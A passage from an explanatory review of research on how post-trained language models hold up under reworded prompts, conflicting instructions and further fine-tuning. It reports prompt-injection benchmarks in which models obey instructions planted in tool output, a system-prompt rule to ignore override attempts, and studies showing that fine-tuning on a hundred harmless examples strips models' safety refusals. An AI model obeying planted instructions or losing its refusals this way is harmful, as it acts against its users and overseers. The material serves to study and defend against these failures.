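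In Laubrock's experiments, too, a little data had a large effect. He added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a set of fine-tuning data. The model became better at telling human from AI writing in newspapers and textbooks, but on chat messages it was now wrong more often than right. The base model's internal activity could support either answer, and the added data determined which one the model gave.

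More post-training doesn't necessarily make a behaviour more robust. Llama-2-7B-Chat had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but its refusals still depended on the first few tokens of its response. Qi and colleagues reduced this dependence using 256 harmful requests and a different kind of example.

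## How wording, format and conflicting instructions disrupt it

People word the same request in many ways and often attach small conditions to it. If instruction-following is robust, neither should make the answer much worse. Leading models do well on IFEval, the standard test, which has 541 prompts with constraints that software can check. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for GPT-5. Newer models also do well when the instructions in a prompt don't conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The configurations averaged 96.6% on one set of tasks without conflicts and 98.3% on another.

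IFEval uses only one wording for each task. Dong and colleagues had a language model write related versions of the prompts, ten per task. Some versions rephrased the prompt, some added a compatible requirement, and some changed the constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passed a task only if it got all ten versions right. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%. Scores fell by 54.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 61.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

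Much of GPT-5's drop comes from the stricter scoring. If it had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, which is less than its actual 78%. Some of the changes also go beyond rewording. Still, a model that can keep to one word limit should be able to keep to a slightly different one, but changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610" made many of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's answers fail.

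### Thinner answers under trivial constraints

A model can also obey a constraint and give a much worse answer, which IFEval would not detect. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical descriptions. They repeated each request with eight different constraints. Six each banned one thing: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or connecting words such as "however". The other two banned commas and either colons or lists. GPT-4o then compared the answers given with and without each constraint and scored both from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness.

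All seven post-trained models gave less comprehensive answers under the constraints. The average loss was 17% for Mistral 7B, 26% for Llama 3.1 8B, 31% for GPT-4o mini, 35% for Llama 3.3 70B, 38% for both Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B, and 48% for Qwen2.5 7B. Some loss is understandable when commas are banned, because writing without them is awkward. A ban on semicolons should hardly affect a writer, yet it lowered Qwen2.5's score by 41.5%.

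For example, when asked how vaccines work, Qwen2.5 wrote 402 words with seven numbered steps. When the request also banned the word "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tried instructions that a company might give its assistant. Telling Qwen2.5 not to open with a phrase such as "Certainly!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113 and its comprehensiveness by 40%. The same instruction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's comprehensiveness by 18%. Asking for a formal, professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 20% for Qwen2.5 and 13% for Llama.

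The researchers checked whether the shorter answers had lost information. Ten people with graduate training in science or engineering compared answers from three of the models without knowing which had been written under a constraint. They rated the constrained answers 17% to 44% less helpful. GPT-4o also listed the factual claims in a sample of unconstrained answers and found 49.8% of them in the constrained ones.

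That last figure probably overstates the loss, because two good answers to the same question often make different points. When Mistral had to write without lists, its answers were slightly longer and scored only 3% lower for comprehensiveness, but they contained just 59% of the original claims. Other material had presumably replaced the rest.

The size of the drop also depends on whether the judge sees the answers together or separately. GPT-4o mini scored Llama 3.1 8B's constrained answers 23.4% lower when it saw both versions together, but only 3.5% lower when it saw each answer alone. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that separate scoring misses most of the damage. Side-by-side scoring may also exaggerate it. The judge was instructed to give scores that distinguish between answers and to count "structured explanation" as part of comprehensiveness, which puts an answer without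 lists at a disadvantage.

### Writing first and rewriting afterwards

The models could have given better answers. In a smaller experiment with ten of the requests, the researchers let each model answer freely and then asked it to rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". The table shows how much of the original length the rewrites kept.

| Model | Constraint given with the request | Answer first, then rewrite |
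|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Qwen2.5's answer about vaccines had 323 words when rewritten this way and kept its seven steps. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the original loss a failure of planning, since the model had the knowledge and could express it under the constraint. The comparison is somewhat biased towards rewriting, because the instruction to rewrite also told the model to remain comprehensive. Another limitation is that the table reports length, and the researchers do not give comprehensiveness scores for the rewritten answers.

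The models' first words support the planning explanation. Llama opened its explanation of a technical term with a bold heading when it had no constraint, but with plain prose when it had one. The next-token probabilities already differed substantially between the two cases over the first three tokens. As with refusals, the opening seems to determine much of what follows. A model that has learned to write thorough answers in one layout may be unable to continue at length once it has started differently.

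The researchers also trained probes to predict an answer's length from the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. The probes explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length, and they worked best on the models that lost the most. This result adds less than it seems to, because if a constraint makes answers much shorter, a probe can predict length just by detecting the constraint, and its predictions improve as the loss grows.

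### Whether the comparison with base models is fair

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning causes the loss, because base models showed no consistent loss. These are GPT-4o's average scores for the three families in which they tested both base and instruction-tuned models.

| Family | Base, no constraint | Base, constrained | Tuned, no constraint | Tuned, constrained |
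|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.01 | 5.33 | 8.28 | 6.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.36 | 5.88 | 8.89 | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.82 | 6.23 | 8.97 | 4.66 |

The base models' answers were much weaker to begin with, so the constraint had less quality to remove. A ban on lists can leave a rambling answer with few details no worse, because it had no good list in the first place. Base models also follow instructions less reliably, and one that ignored the constraint would show no loss either. The researchers report that two of the tuned models followed the constraint about 95% of the time, but they give no such figure for the base models.

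"No consistent loss" also understates the losses of two of the three base models. Mistral's scores fell under seven of the eight constraints and Llama's under six. Mistral's average loss was 11% before tuning and 17% after, which is not a large difference. The case against tuning depends mainly on Qwen2.5, whose tuned version seems to have done worse under constraints than its base model. Even this comparison is rough, because the judge saw base answers only alongside other base answers and may have scored them more leniently.

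A fairer test would use base models that answer well. Lin and colleagues showed that a fixed prompt with three examples can bring a base model close to its post-trained version. If a base model with that prompt stayed thorough when commas were banned, tuning would be the likely cause of the problem. If it also wrote much less, the cause would be the style of answer, whether the model adopted it through tuning or prompting. The existing results show that small constraints can disrupt the thorough answers post-training produces, but not that a base model could give equally thorough answers and maintain them under the same constraints.

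### Labels and paraphrases

Another kind of sensitivity seems to predate instruction tuning. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 tuned models exam questions from MMLU and told them to reply with only the label of the right option. Average accuracy was 63% when the options were labelled with numbers, 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 81% with numbers and 8% with Roman numerals.

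The models still knew the subject matter, but many gave a number when the instruction called for a letter or a Roman numeral. Lim and Lim counted a reply as correct only if it was exactly the right label. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, 99% of replies used an allowed label when the labels were numbers, compared with 51% for letters and 44% for Roman numerals. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help significantly.

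Lim and Lim then compared five tuned models with their base versions, both with and without worked examples. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between the best and worst labels in only five. The gap shrank by about 26 percentage points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but grew in the 1.5-billion-parameter one, because tuning improved answers labelled with numbers and hardly affected the others. The preference for certain labels therefore appears to come from pretraining, and tuning does not reliably remove it.

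Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model for a single task. The models had to judge whether a passage answered a search query, and Choi used their judgements to rank passages. GPT-5.5 drafted paraphrases of the instruction, which he checked and revised where necessary. He defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ranking score across ten of them:

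S = Std( M(θ, I₁), …, M(θ, I₁₀) )

M is the score, between 0 and 1, of a model with weights θ given instruction I. Choi further trained copies of each model on 10,000 examples, all with the same instruction, and tested them on wordings they had not seen. Before this training, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording.

| Model | Before | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
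|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the largest, neither change was statistically reliable, but the difference between the two training instructions was. The 8B model was already fairly stable, so it had less room to improve. All of these models had been instruction-tuned before Choi started, so his results concern additional training on one task and don't establish what the original tuning did.

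His work also shows that the results depend on how sensitivity is measured. When the 8B model wrote out its answers in a test on product searches, it appeared to become more sensitive after training. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two possible labels, the increase disappeared with one training instruction and nearly disappeared with the other. Badly formatted replies can't explain the difference, since 99.8% of the written answers used a valid label.

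### Training on noisy instructions

If a model depends too much on exact wording, an obvious remedy is to train it on messier instructions. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models on about 123,000 examples. They damaged instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing or inserting words, or by adding spelling mistakes, and varied the share of damaged instructions from none to all. They left the training answers unchanged, then tested the models on instructions with the same kinds of damage.

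Most of the gains were about a percentage point or less. The largest benefit on damaged instructions was on BIG-Bench Hard, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows its accuracy.

| Training | Clean test instructions | Damaged test instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.7% | 54.9% |
| Clean instructions | 66.8% | 50.6% |
| Half of the instructions damaged | 67.0% | 54.8% |

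Ordinary tuning had made the smaller Qwen worse at handling damaged instructions, and noisy training only brought it back to the level of the base model. The test prompts included worked examples, which help a base model recognize the task. Ordinary tuning improved the other three models' performance on damaged instructions.

Even after noisy training, the model scored 12 points lower on damaged instructions than on clean ones. Part of that gap exists because the damage sometimes removed information the model needed to answer. One test question, for example, asked for the sentence with "the correct adjective order", but the damage changed this to "the following adjective order", which left no criterion for choosing a sentence.

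Noise in the training instructions also did little harm. Alajrami and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions with all their words shuffled, and it scored slightly higher on BIG-Bench Hard and on school mathematics than a copy trained on normal instructions. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a base model can learn to follow instructions from answers alone. If the instructions in the training data matter so little, damaging them is unlikely to change the results much.

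These experiments on labels, paraphrases and noise all used open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Lim and Lim also compressed their models to 4 bits per weight, which may have made them less reliable. In Choi's experiments the larger models were much less sensitive to wording, and Dong and colleagues found GPT-5 the most consistent of the 46 models they tested. The results for small models therefore probably overstate how much a paraphrase affects the leading models of 2026. It is less clear whether small constraints still make those leading models less thorough. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found a greater loss of thoroughness in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion-parameter one, but they did not test any of the leading models.

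### Instructions and data in one stream

Assistants also have to distinguish which instructions in their input to follow. If a user asks for a German translation of "What is the capital of France?", the model should translate the question, but it may answer "Paris" instead. The question looks like a request, and post-training has taught the model to respond to requests.

Ordinary software can usually keep commands separate from data. A program that sorts a list of names doesn't treat any of the names as a command. A language model receives commands and data together as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them.

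The model processes the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. The chat template marks where each message begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has to learn what they imply from training. Nothing in the network's design prevents a sentence on a web page from influencing the answer in the same way as a sentence from the user.

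An assistant can't ignore every instruction in a document either. If a user asks it to install a program by following the steps in the manual, it should carry out those steps. It has to work out whose wishes a piece of text expresses and whether anyone with authority has asked it to act on them. The problem became more serious when assistants began to read emails, files and search results on their own, because much of what they read now comes from people neither the developer nor the user has reason to trust.

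### An order of priority

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models often give a developer's instructions no more weight than text from users or third parties. They proposed training models to follow an explicit order of priority, with the system message, which contains general rules, above the user's message, and the user's message above the output of tools such as a search engine. OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system message and the user's message.

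Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule in terms of sets of responses. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose a developer sets a limit of 50 words. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions by answering in French within the limit. If the user asks for 200 words, no response can satisfy both, so the developer's limit stands. If the formula is taken literally, a user who asks for 200 words in French gets neither, because Cᵢ covers the whole request. A sensible assistant would still answer in French within the limit.

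According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2024 method used GPT-3.5 Turbo and relied on language models as judges. Guo and colleagues replaced the judges with short programs and trained GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning. In each task, a higher-priority message sets a simple rule, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", and a lower-priority message pushes the model to break it. Another model writes the lower-priority message during training, so the conflicts get harder as the trained model improves. The rules are deliberately easy to follow, so a failure means that the model chose the wrong instruction, not that it was unable to do the task.

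Such training can teach a model to refuse anything that resembles a conflict. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a question about a password described as not confidential in the higher-priority message. They counted refusing these requests as a failure.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics tutor whose developer has told it not to give away answers. When a student asks for just the solution to an equation, the tutor should offer a first step instead. After training, the average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table gives some of the scores before and after training.

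| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System message against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Share of chat comparisons won against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between the system message and the developer, and it made ordinary conversation slightly worse. OpenAI lists the last two results under the heading "No capability regressions", while Guo and colleagues acknowledge slight regressions. A developer may accept these regressions in an assistant that reads emails from strangers, but less readily in one that only chats.

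*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to make sure that a model learns which message has priority and not some other pattern. It takes two instructions for processing a text and runs a program for each to produce the two possible answers. One instruction goes in the system message and the other in the user's message, and the preferred answer is the one that follows the system message. Then the two instructions swap places, which reverses the preference. A model can't do well on both examples by favouring one kind of instruction, so it has to use the source of each instruction to choose between them.

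Other researchers have changed the network's input. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes Instructional Segment Embedding, which adds a learned signal to every token to show whether it comes from the system message, the user or the data. With an ordinary chat template, the model has to carry that information forward from a marker that may be thousands of tokens back.

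### How well models keep to it

McCauley and colleagues' IH-Benchmark contains 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asks for something that the system message forbids, and models kept to the system message 84.6% of the time on average. In the others, a tool returns text with an instruction that the user never gave, and models kept to the user's request 69.6% of the time on average. The models had scored above 96% without conflicts, so most of these failures can't come from a general inability to follow instructions.

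| Model | System message over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

The best models get nearly perfect scores on this test, but a model that handles one kind of conflict well may handle the other badly, as Grok's scores show. Models were better at protecting information and refusing unauthorized actions than at ignoring smaller intrusions. When a tool's output included an instruction to change the form of the answer, such as its language, they kept the original form only about half the time. Developers have probably concentrated on the more dangerous failures.

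A model can get a high score without finishing the user's tasks, because in most conflicts with tool output it passes if it doesn't follow the stray instruction. Each scenario has only one user message, so the results don't show what happens in long conversations, where an assistant's character can drift.

Stating the rules more firmly in the prompt often helps. When the system message added that the model should ignore attempts to override it, average compliance with its rules in the face of direct requests to break them rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A detailed warning about text from tools raised compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 stayed at about 5%. The warning seems to work only if the model has already been trained to have some ability to act on it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports that an earlier test, IHEval,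 found little benefit from stating the order of priority in the prompt.

Newer models, too, still have more trouble with misleading instructions in outside text than with those from users. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for deliberate attempts to make its models follow the wrong instructions. The GPT-5.6 model Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when the attempt came directly from a user and 3.77% when it came through content the model was processing.

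## How later fine-tuning weakens it

Unlike rewording a prompt, further training changes a model's weights. Researchers call it benign fine-tuning when the data is harmless and nobody means to weaken the model's trained behaviour. Such training still weakens that behaviour, most clearly the model's refusals. A company that trains an assistant to tutor schoolchildren may end up with one that also explains how to commit fraud, even though there was nothing about fraud in the training data.

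### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions, including Alpaca and Dolly. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by the companies' usage policies, and used GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through Alpaca, 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the worst score, compared with 1.8% for the original model, which was tested with a different system message. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories with the most harmful answers. The fine-tuned models still did ordinary tasks well, so a company that tested only its own task could easily miss the change.

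Guo, Chen and colleagues found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) that fine-tuning on as few as 100 ordinary examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, each in three versions: as released, after extra training on 256 refusals, and after extra training on about 10,000 refusals. They fine-tuned all the weights of each version on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, then repeated the test with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models answered harmfully, averaged over two runs.

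| Model and data | As released, before | As released, after | With 256 refusals, after | With 10,000 refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 6.2 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 7.3 | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 6.2 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 7.3 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |

The versions with extra refusal training had answered none of the requests harmfully before the fine-tuning. A Llama model trained to refuse through DPO did no better, as its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 67%. On another test, StrongReject, extra refusal training had raised the share of requests that a model handled safely from 44.8% to 90.5%, but fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples lowered it to 47.0%.

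The fine-tuning in this study was rather harsh. Llama's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples, and to 28.0% after 5,000, where guessing would give 25%. A developer would probably notice that the model trained on 5,000 examples was broken. But Qwen lost only about five points on MMLU after 100 examples, and its refusals still mostly disappeared, so general damage can't fully explain the loss of refusals.

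Guo and colleagues also found that refusals suffered more than other skills they had taught by fine-tuning. Much of that comparison is uninformative because the models already had the skills. Llama, for example, answered 92.6% of the questions in a science test before any of this teaching. The most informative case is Qwen's recall of news articles, where teaching had raised the score from 32.1 to 39.4. After the 100 ordinary examples, the score was still 37.9. Qwen kept most of that gain but lost most of the refusals it had also recently learned.

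### The pull of the pretraining data

Ji, Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to the amount of data used to train each behaviour (*Language Models Resist Alignment*, 2024). They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to what they learned in pretraining.

One argument treats a language model as a program that compresses text. If the model gives the next token a probability of p, software can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with 1/16 takes four, so better prediction means better compression. A model of limited size that has to compress several datasets does best by fitting the largest one closely, because a small loss per token adds up over a long text. When new data takes up some of the model's capacity, losing accuracy on the smallest dataset adds the fewest bits to the total.

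Under some simplifying assumptions, Ji and colleagues derive that a small amount of new data disturbs the model's fit to each old dataset in inverse proportion to its size:

|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| · ΔKL₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets, and ΔKL is the change in the KL divergence between the model and each dataset. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force acts on both and the softer one stretches further.

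The models in *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, were trained on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The ratio is about 138, so a disturbance should move such a model about that many times as far from its fine-tuning data as from its pretraining data. The 4 billion tokens include two passes through the same examples, and counting each example once would double the ratio. The result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the derivation leaves out constant factors.

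The formula also ignores the order of training. If the model compressed all its data together, the fine-tuning examples would carry 4/554 of the weight, or 0.7%, and fine-tuning would hardly have changed the model in the first place. Fine-tuning does change the model, presumably because the examples come last and training no longer includes the pretraining text.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. One, which they call resistance, is that a model moves back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. They divided a fine-tuning dataset into three parts, saved the model after each part, and trained the saved versions on one another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models and three datasets. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, training the second version on the first's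 answers gave a loss of 0.159, compared with 0.202 for the reverse. In other comparisons the gap was as small as 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two losses are also measured on different texts, so the lower loss may only mean that the earlier version's answers are easier to predict.

The other prediction, rebound, is that a model with more fine-tuning loses the trained behaviour faster when it is later trained to do the opposite. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, and then on a smaller number of examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started out better, but they declined faster and became worse than the others before the decline levelled off. The drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

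These experiments used data that taught the opposite behaviour, which benign fine-tuning does not. Guo and colleagues' results with harmless data only partly support rebound. In all four rows of the table, models with 256 extra refusals ended up worse than models with none, but models with 10,000 did better than models with 256.

A more basic difficulty with elasticity is that a model answering a harmful request is following an instruction, which base models often don't do. If fine-tuning simply returned the model to its pretrained state, the model should start to continue requests with more requests, as GPT-3 did. Kissane and colleagues also found that base models refused about half of harmful requests, whereas some of the fine-tuned models in the table refused far fewer. They used different requests and mostly different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that fine-tuning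 on harmless examples does more than return a model to its pretrained state. Elasticity is better at explaining why what a model learns in pretraining lasts. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that tendencies its models had learned before post-training persisted through harmless further training.

### Curvature and sensitive directions

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why harmless training weakens a model's refusals. The damage is surprising because refusals seem to depend on only a few of the billions of directions in which an update can move the weights, so an unrelated update should mostly miss them. In a model with 3 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, for example, only about one part in three million of a random update's squared length would lie along the sensitive directions.

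They define the damage as the KL divergence between the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, measured on requests that test the behaviour in question. For a small change Δ in the weights, it is about

damage ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the answers react to a change in each direction. A direction in which they react strongly has high curvature.

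Their account needs three conditions. A small number of directions must hold nearly all of the sensitivity. The first step of fine-tuning must almost avoid those directions, so that the training looks safe. And the slope of the fine-tuning loss must change along the way, so that later steps turn towards them. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H describes how that gradient changes from place to place, then after a short training time t the weights have moved by

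Δ(t) ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

The term with g does little harm, because g hardly points in the sensitive directions. The term with H g can point straight into them, and it grows with the square of the time. Since the damage depends on the square of the movement, it grows with the fourth power:

damage ≥ γ² t⁴ / 8, approximately

Here γ is the smallest strength the account allows for the turn. Training for twice as long would then cause 16 times the damage, compared with four times if the first step had already pointed in a sensitive direction.

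A model that behaves like this seems fine for a while and then fails quickly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, observed something similar when they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 5,000 examples from Dolly. They tracked how far the weights moved towards those of a copy trained on harmful answers. Most of that movement came early, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score fell below 1. This resembles the pattern Springer and colleagues predict, but a threshold beyond which the model stops refusing could also explain it, and the fourth-power law applies only to the beginning of training.

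Springer and colleagues call the loss "structurally inevitable", but their proof applies only where the three conditions hold. They confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They could not check whether the training path turns towards those directions, because calculating H g for a model of this size takes too much computation. Instead, they fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and measured how far the finished weights had moved in the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this score separated the harmful datasets from most of the benign ones. With LoRA, the separation was not clear. A high score shows only that the weights ended up in a sensitive region, which could happen whether or not the training path turned.

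Guo and colleagues took similar measurements and located the change near the model's output. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals in one part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupted refusals by making this part of the network more sensitive. But the increase may also be a result of the disruption. Their measure uses gradients for the words of a refusal, and these are close to zero while the model is almost certain to refuse. If refusals become less likely for any reason, the gradients grow, and so does the measured sensitivity.

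### Conflict with individual examples

An older explanation is that particular training examples cause the loss. Training on any example changes the weights, and some harmless examples may change them in ways that weaken the refusals. If this were the whole cause, a developer could prevent the loss by leaving those examples out.

Guo and colleagues tested this by using two existing methods to rank the Alpaca examples, then fine-tuning Llama on the 100 that conflicted least with refusals. With one method, the three versions of the model answered between 53% and 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. With the other method, they answered 62% to 71%, and the version with 10,000 extra refusals answered more harmful requests after training on low-conflict examples than on random ones. So conflict affects how severe the loss is, but avoiding the most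 conflicting examples doesn't prevent it. Because the ranking is relative, even the lowest-ranked examples may conflict with refusals to some degree.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used the size of each training example's gradient to measure how strongly it would change a model. They chose 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples in different ways and trained two models on each selection. Before this training, Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 2.1% of the test requests. The rate rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection and 5.8% after training on examples with medium-sized gradients. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 3.2% to 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9% respectively.

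The examples with large gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, such as a category label. An assistant trained to write full replies assigns these short answers a low probability, so they cause large updates. After training on them, the models' output also moved somewhat closer to the base model's, which Bach and colleagues see as a sign of elasticity. But the gradients showed only a weak tendency to point back towards the base model's weights, and it appeared in different parts of the two networks.

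The three explanations are compatible. A large update from one example can move the weights into a sensitive region, and the amount of pretraining data may help explain why they move so easily. It seems clearest that little of the model has to change. Guo and colleagues found that the internal signal for a refusal still built up in the fine-tuned model's later layers, but the signal for complying had become stronger. When they started the model's answers with an apology, harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. This agrees with the earlier finding that refusals depend on an answer's first few tokens. A hundred examples that begin by helping may be enough to make a helpful opening more likely than a refusal.

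The researchers offer another experiment as proof that the last layer is responsible. They copied its activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. That result was almost certain, because the model does almost no further computation between the last layer and choosing a word. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative.

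### Choosing the training examples

Filtering out openly harmful text doesn't solve the problem, since the text that causes it is harmless. A developer can instead choose examples by their effect on the model. Bach and colleagues trained three models with LoRA on four tasks in a row: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. In each batch they kept the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to the median. The table compares this method with others and gives the percentage of harmful requests the models answered, averaged over the four stages.

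| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Selection did best with all three models, and they still learned the new tasks. Average performance on those tasks was 1.8 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for Qwen2.5, 3.9 points higher for Qwen3 and about the same for Llama, partly because the models forgot less between tasks. After the medical questions, Qwen3 lost 32.5 points in mathematics with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.5 with selection. The method needs 51% more computation. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected refusals even better, but lowered performance on the new tasks by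 0.8 to 1.9 points. Results varied widely from one stage to the next, however, and a Llama model that answers 18% of harmful requests is still much less safe than the developer's original model.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, score each example by whether training on it would make a refusal less likely:

score = g · ∇S

Here g is the gradient for the example, and ∇S is the gradient of a simple measure of safety, which is how strongly the model favours "I", the usual first word of a refusal, over "Sure" when it answers a harmful request. A high score means the example would push the model towards "Sure". The procedure first fine-tunes the model on all the examples and tests it. If the model fails, the procedure removes the examples with the highest scores, trains again from the original model and repeats the test. If no version is both safe and useful after a set number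 of attempts, it rejects the job.

Scoring takes about as much computation as one pass through the data, and each failed attempt adds another round of training. Hu and colleagues report that their models always answered fewer than 6% of harmful requests and remained useful for their tasks. They tested the method mainly on ordinary datasets mixed with harmful examples. Those harmful examples should be easier to single out than the ordinary examples that weakened models in the other studies.

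### Adding refusals to the data

A developer can also include examples of refusals in the new training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. It was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more hardly helped, and the model was still less safe than before it was trained on Alpaca. The researchers suspect that imitating refusals can't replace the model's earlier preference training.

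Guo and colleagues got much better results by adding the refusals afterwards. Ten refusal examples cut harmful answers to 0% in models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000. The repair left most other scores about the same or slightly higher, except that two fully fine-tuned models trained earlier on 10,000 refusals lost 11 and 13 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. A model can also reach 0% by refusing too much, which the study's general tests wouldn't necessarily reveal. A developer who repairs a model this way should therefore check how it responds to innocent questions that sound dangerous.

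### Limiting how far the weights move

LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, preserved refusals well when there was little training data. Guo and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning and with ASAM, a method that looks for solutions where small weight changes matter less. These are the results for Llama 3.1 as released, which started with an MMLU score of 68.6%.

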